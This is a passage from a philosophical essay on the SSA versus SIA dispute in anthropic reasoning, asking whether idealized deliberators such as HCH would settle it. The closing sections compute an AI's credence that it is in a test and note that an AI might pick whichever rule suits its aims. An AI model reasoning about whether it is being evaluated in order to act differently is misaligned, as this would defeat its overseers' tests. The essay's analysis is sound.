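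Hugh would also discover consequences that nobody has noticed yet. Dieks used something like SIA against the doomsday argument in 1992, and Grace used SIA in 2010 to argue that the Great Filter probably lies ahead of us. In the 18 years between, a person could have adopted SIA partly because it seemed to remove a reason for gloom about the future. With enough time, Hugh could list nearly everything each rule commits its followers to, so people could choose between the rules knowing those consequences.

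An idealized deliberator would still have to weigh the items on the list. Adelstein and Bostrom agree that an Adam who follows SSA, with all humans in his reference class, should expect the deer. Adelstein thinks this is absurd, while Bostrom finds it deeply counterintuitive but defensible, and neither has made a mistake that the other could point out.

We can describe such a disagreement in Bayesian terms. Suppose two people begin with even odds between the rules and consider only two objections, the deer and the presumptuous philosopher. One thinks a correct rule is a hundred times less likely to imply the deer result than the presumptuous philosopher result, and ends up 99% confident of SIA. The other thinks the reverse and ends up 99% confident of SSA. Both have calculated correctly from their own sense of how bad each result is. Hugh could ask copies of himself how bad the deer result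 is, but even a million of them would give him little more than his own opinion, because they have the same intuitions as he does.

### Whether intuitions are evidence

An intuition about a case is evidence only if we have some reason to think such intuitions tend to be right. We can often check our sense of where a ball will land, and it would be surprising if that sense were usually wrong. But nobody has checked a feeling about how confident Adam should be, and Armstrong suspects that our ancestors had no need for reliable feelings about duplicated people.

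Intuitions about the presumptuous philosopher are especially open to doubt because the numbers are so large. Few people can feel the difference between a trillion observers and a trillion trillion, so their shock at the philosopher may reflect a failure to grasp the numbers. One way to test this is to use smaller ones. If T2 has only twice as many observers as T1, SIA raises its probability from 50% to 67%, and it would clearly still be reasonable for the philosopher to want to run the experiment.

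The same treatment makes SSA look better too. In Adelstein's example of the device that destroys the world on a 47, SSA raised the probability of a 47 from 2% to about 95% because survival would make the total population a thousand times larger. If survival would only double the population, the probability rises to 3.9%. This is no longer alarming, although any departure from the known chance of 2% is still odd.

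With small numbers, only a conflict between two principles remains: that the bare fact that I exist should not affect my views about physics, and that a known chance should fix my expectations about an event that hasn't happened yet. Discounting our reactions to large numbers therefore removes much of the force of the best-known objections to both rules and leaves deliberators with weaker, more abstract intuitions.

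The deliberators would also have to decide how much to trust far-fetched thought experiments. In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Adelstein acknowledges that one might doubt their usefulness, but sets the question aside. He does argue that a scenario can be informative even if it could never arise, because we can still ask what someone who believed she was in it should expect. Deliberators who disagreed would have to discard most of the arguments on both sides.

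### How they might come to agree

The simplest way to reach agreement would be for someone to find a decisive argument. In *Sleeping Beauty*, Ackermans (2024) claims to have one for the answer 1/3. It uses an analogy in which Beauty has a lucid dream on each day. It also uses ordinary Bayesian updating, a principle of indifference between places she can't tell apart, and the Principal Principle, which ties credences to known chances. Ackermans thinks these steps should be uncontroversial and that no earlier defence of 1/2 provides a way to resist them.

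Some philosophers who answer 1/2 already reject steps of this kind. Kierland and Monton deny that ordinary updating always applies to self-locating beliefs, and Bostrom denies that people who know where they are must always set their credences by known chances. Ackermans would have to show that these philosophers are mistaken, or that the argument does not rely on the claims they deny. Even a successful argument about Beauty might not settle the choice between SSA and SIA, because some philosophers, including Kierland and Monton, treat extra people differently from extra wakings.

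An impossibility theorem could also bring people together. Such a theorem shows that several attractive claims can't all be true, so everyone has to give one up. The argument about the order in which people learn their place already has this form. In the case of the machine that makes one person on heads and ten on tails, at least one of these claims must go:

| Claim | Who gives it up |
|---|---|
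| Before a woman sees her room number, her credence in heads should be 1/2 | Followers of SIA |
| After she sees that she is in room 1, it should be 1/2 | Followers of SSA who put everyone in the rooms in one class |
| She should update on the number in the ordinary way | Kierland and Monton, in the equivalent case of Sleeping Beauty, and arguably Bostrom, with his theory of observer-moments |

The theorem would settle the dispute if everyone found the same claim easiest to give up. Adelstein is confident that it is the claim in the first row. Someone equally confident that her existence is no evidence about a coin toss will give up a different claim, and the theorem can't show that she is wrong to do so. But it does rule out keeping all three, which most people would probably want to do before seeing the proof. A stronger theorem might derive the same conflict from claims that, with one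 exception, nobody would reject.

Deliberators might also prefer the simpler rule. Unlike SIA, SSA needs a reference class. This seems a fair criticism of SSA if the class changes from case to case, but it is a weaker one if the class is always all observers, since that rule is simple despite some unpleasant consequences. SIA is also less simple than its formula suggests, because its followers have to decide whether two identical computations count as two people, and they need a measure for infinite worlds.

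It is also unclear why simplicity should count here. In science, we can check whether simple theories have tended to make better predictions than complicated ones. We have no comparable record for rules about self-locating belief, since followers of both rules can make sense of everything we have observed. Deliberators could decide to value simplicity anyway, but that would be another judgement on which they might disagree.

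### What might keep them apart

SSA and SIA may be coherent rivals. SSA with a fixed reference class is equivalent to SIA with different priors, so checking for inconsistency can't rule out one without ruling out the other. If deliberation only removes errors and contradictions, a follower of SSA and a follower of SIA could deliberate indefinitely without either changing their mind.

The outcome may also depend on the order in which people meet the cases. Order would not matter to a perfect Bayesian, who would multiply the odds by the same factors either way, but real people tend to explain away objections to views they already hold. Suppose a student starts with even odds between SSA and SIA, and at that point would count the deer as evidence of 20 to 1 against SSA and the presumptuous philosopher as evidence of 20 to 1 against SIA. She hears about the deer first and becomes 95% confident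 of SIA. By the time she hears about the philosopher, she has learned to accept odd results from SIA, so she counts that case as evidence of only 2 to 1 against it and ends up 91% confident of SIA. A student who hears the cases in the reverse order, and reacts in the same way, ends up 91% confident of SSA.

A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), an essay by Wei Dai, makes a similar point about ethics. If a plan for reflection begins with learning many facts, someone has to choose their order, and each fact changes how a person sees the later ones. The commenter expects slightly different versions of the same process to lead to strongly conflicting conclusions. Deliberators could reduce the problem by having many groups study the cases in different orders and then compare conclusions. If the groups still disagreed, they would know that the order had influenced them, but not which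 order was best.

A further difficulty of this kind is that the definition of HCH can allow more than one answer. Suppose that whenever Hugh hears the question "SSA or SIA?", he asks the machine the same question and repeats its answer. Whichever answer the machine gives, Hugh gives it too, so the machine has imitated him correctly. A commenter raised the general problem, and Christiano agreed that if the chain of questions never ends, the definition allows a whole class of solutions. He added that someone would have to rule out the bad ones. Hugh avoids the circle if he only asks questions simpler than the one he received, but he may find no simpler question whose answer determines how much the deer should count.

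Dai doubts that more time would be enough. He thinks humans are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad, and are easily misled by plausible-sounding arguments. He also thinks they don't know how to improve at philosophy because they don't understand what it is. His earlier essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* starts from the idea that philosophy is what we do with confusing questions when we have no other established method for answering them. The dispute between SSA and SIA fits this description well, and the tests by accuracy and bets were attempts to supply such a method.

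Dai offers his essay as an alternative to the "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would take its time to think before making irreversible choices. The philosopher Toby Ord, who discusses the Long Reflection in *The Precipice*, replied that he sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He agrees that we would have to improve our abilities along the way, though he isn't sure how to give a clear meaning to the claim that humans are bad at philosophy. Both take some hope from the progress people have made over thousands of years, though Dai finds it mysterious. If people can become better at philosophy, and not only spend longer on it, our present inability to choose between the rules is weaker evidence of what they would eventually conclude.

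### The record so far

According to Adelstein, Carter formulated the doomsday argument in 1983. About four decades of debate since then have not produced agreement. Adelstein defended SIA in 2024, and Brewer, Lewis and Goodman defended a rule that gives the same results as SSA in 2026.

The closest thing to a vote is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, which included the Sleeping Beauty problem. Of the roughly 430 who answered, 27.7% accepted or leaned towards 1/3, 18.6% accepted or leaned towards 1/2, and 53.4% gave some other answer. According to PhilPeople, which publishes the results, the neutral options were "agnostic", "too unclear to answer" and "no fact of the matter". The 53.4% figure combines these with every other alternative, so it doesn't show how many philosophers were undecided and how many rejected the question.

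Among those who chose one of the two standard answers, about 60% chose 1/3, which fits Burock's impression that its supporters are ahead. The lead is modest and only indirect evidence about SSA and SIA. Philosophers could skip the question, so those who answered had probably thought about it more than most of their colleagues. Even so, neither answer came close to a majority of everyone who answered.

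We can't tell from the survey whether opinion on Sleeping Beauty is changing, because the 2009 edition did not include the problem. On the 30 questions that appeared in both editions, most answers gained or lost less than two percentage points among the philosophers who took part both times. Individuals may have changed their minds in opposite directions, but there was little sign of general movement towards agreement.

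People in this field do respond to arguments, but their stated changes of view are mostly revisions of the view they already held. Bostrom used Adam and Eve to reject the version of SSA that puts all observers in one reference class, but he replaced it with another version of SSA rather than SIA. In his reply to Dai, Ord describes the change in his views about reflection as more a sharpening of what he had written before than a disagreement with it.

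This is only weak evidence about idealized deliberators. A few dozen people working part-time for forty years have done a tiny fraction of what three million years of work could do, and mathematicians have sometimes needed centuries to solve a problem. The kind of disagreement that remains is more discouraging. Bostrom, Olum and Adelstein know one another's examples or arguments and mostly agree about what each rule implies, so their disagreement doesn't seem to come from a missing calculation. A new kind of argument could still resolve it, but nobody can say how likely one is.

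### If they never agree

If the deliberators finish without agreeing on a rule, they might conclude that reason permits both rules. This view is called permissivism. In the same survey, 70% accepted or leaned towards the claim that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% rejected it or leaned against it. Kierland and Monton take a permissivist view of Sleeping Beauty, while Neal's argument about Beauty and the Prince counts against it.

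An AI that defers to the deliberators would then be allowed to use either rule, but it would still need a number. In the example with 1,000 tests and either 1,000 or 999,000 real episodes, its credence that it is in a test could be 25% (under SSA) or 0.2% (under SIA). If it could choose afresh each time, it might pick whichever figure suited what it already wanted to do. Its developers would therefore have good reason to fix the rule in advance, along with the reference class if they chose SSA, but they could not claim that the deliberators had shown their choice to be correct.

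Alternatively, the deliberators might think that exactly one rule is right but be unsure which. Suppose they give 60% credence to SIA and 40% to SSA. The AI can then average the two rules' answers, weighted by those credences, and be about 10% confident that it is being tested. This is a definite figure, and further evidence can change it in the usual way. But averaging does not always produce moderate results. If SIA puts all its weight on infinite universes, an AI that is 60% confident in SIA must be at least 60% confident that the universe is infinite, even if it looks finite. Evidence for a finite universe could lower that figure only by also lowering the AI's confidence in SIA.

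The AI would also need to know how the deliberators were divided. Their average confidence in SIA could be 60% because each of them is 60% confident, in which case they all endorse the average. But if six in ten are certain of SIA and the rest are certain of SSA, the AI would be choosing a compromise for them that none of them endorses. In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, so it might refuse to rely on either rule where the two give different answers.

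The deliberators might instead conclude that there is no correct credence for either rule to capture. Russell (2023), in *Sleeping Beauty's evidence*, sums up his view of what Beauty's evidence supports as "That depends." A permissivist would still say that each woman in the numbered rooms has a reasonable opinion about the coin, whereas Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for such cases.

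In a discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, one commenter compares reflection on values to finding the prime factors of an enormous number. A century of computing might find only 2 and 7 and miss the others, so even the best process a person can think of may fail. Another replies that a number has its factors whatever method we use, whereas on some views of ethics there is nothing to find apart from what the process produces. The dispute about SSA and SIA partly resembles each case. The universe has some number of observers whether or not anyone deliberates, and an AI is either in a test or not. But it is less clear that a fact of this kind determines how confident a reasoner should be before she can find out.

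If the question has no correct answer, an AI can still decide how to act by using Armstrong's theory or one like it. It would then need to know whether to care about total or average results across its copies, so the deliberators would have to settle a question about values instead of one about belief. If someone asked the AI how likely it was to be in a test, it could honestly say only that each assumption gives a probability and that neither probability is correct.

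Nobody can run HCH, so a real AI would have to predict what the deliberators would say. Christiano describes a version built from a prediction algorithm, and notes that it can't be more capable than that algorithm. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the deliberators would agree on SIA, a 20% chance that they would agree on SSA, and a 30% chance that they wouldn't agree. If it splits the last 30% evenly between the two rules, its credence that it is in a test is about 9%. It would have to act on a mixture like this even if the deliberators, given their three million years, would all have chosen the same rule.
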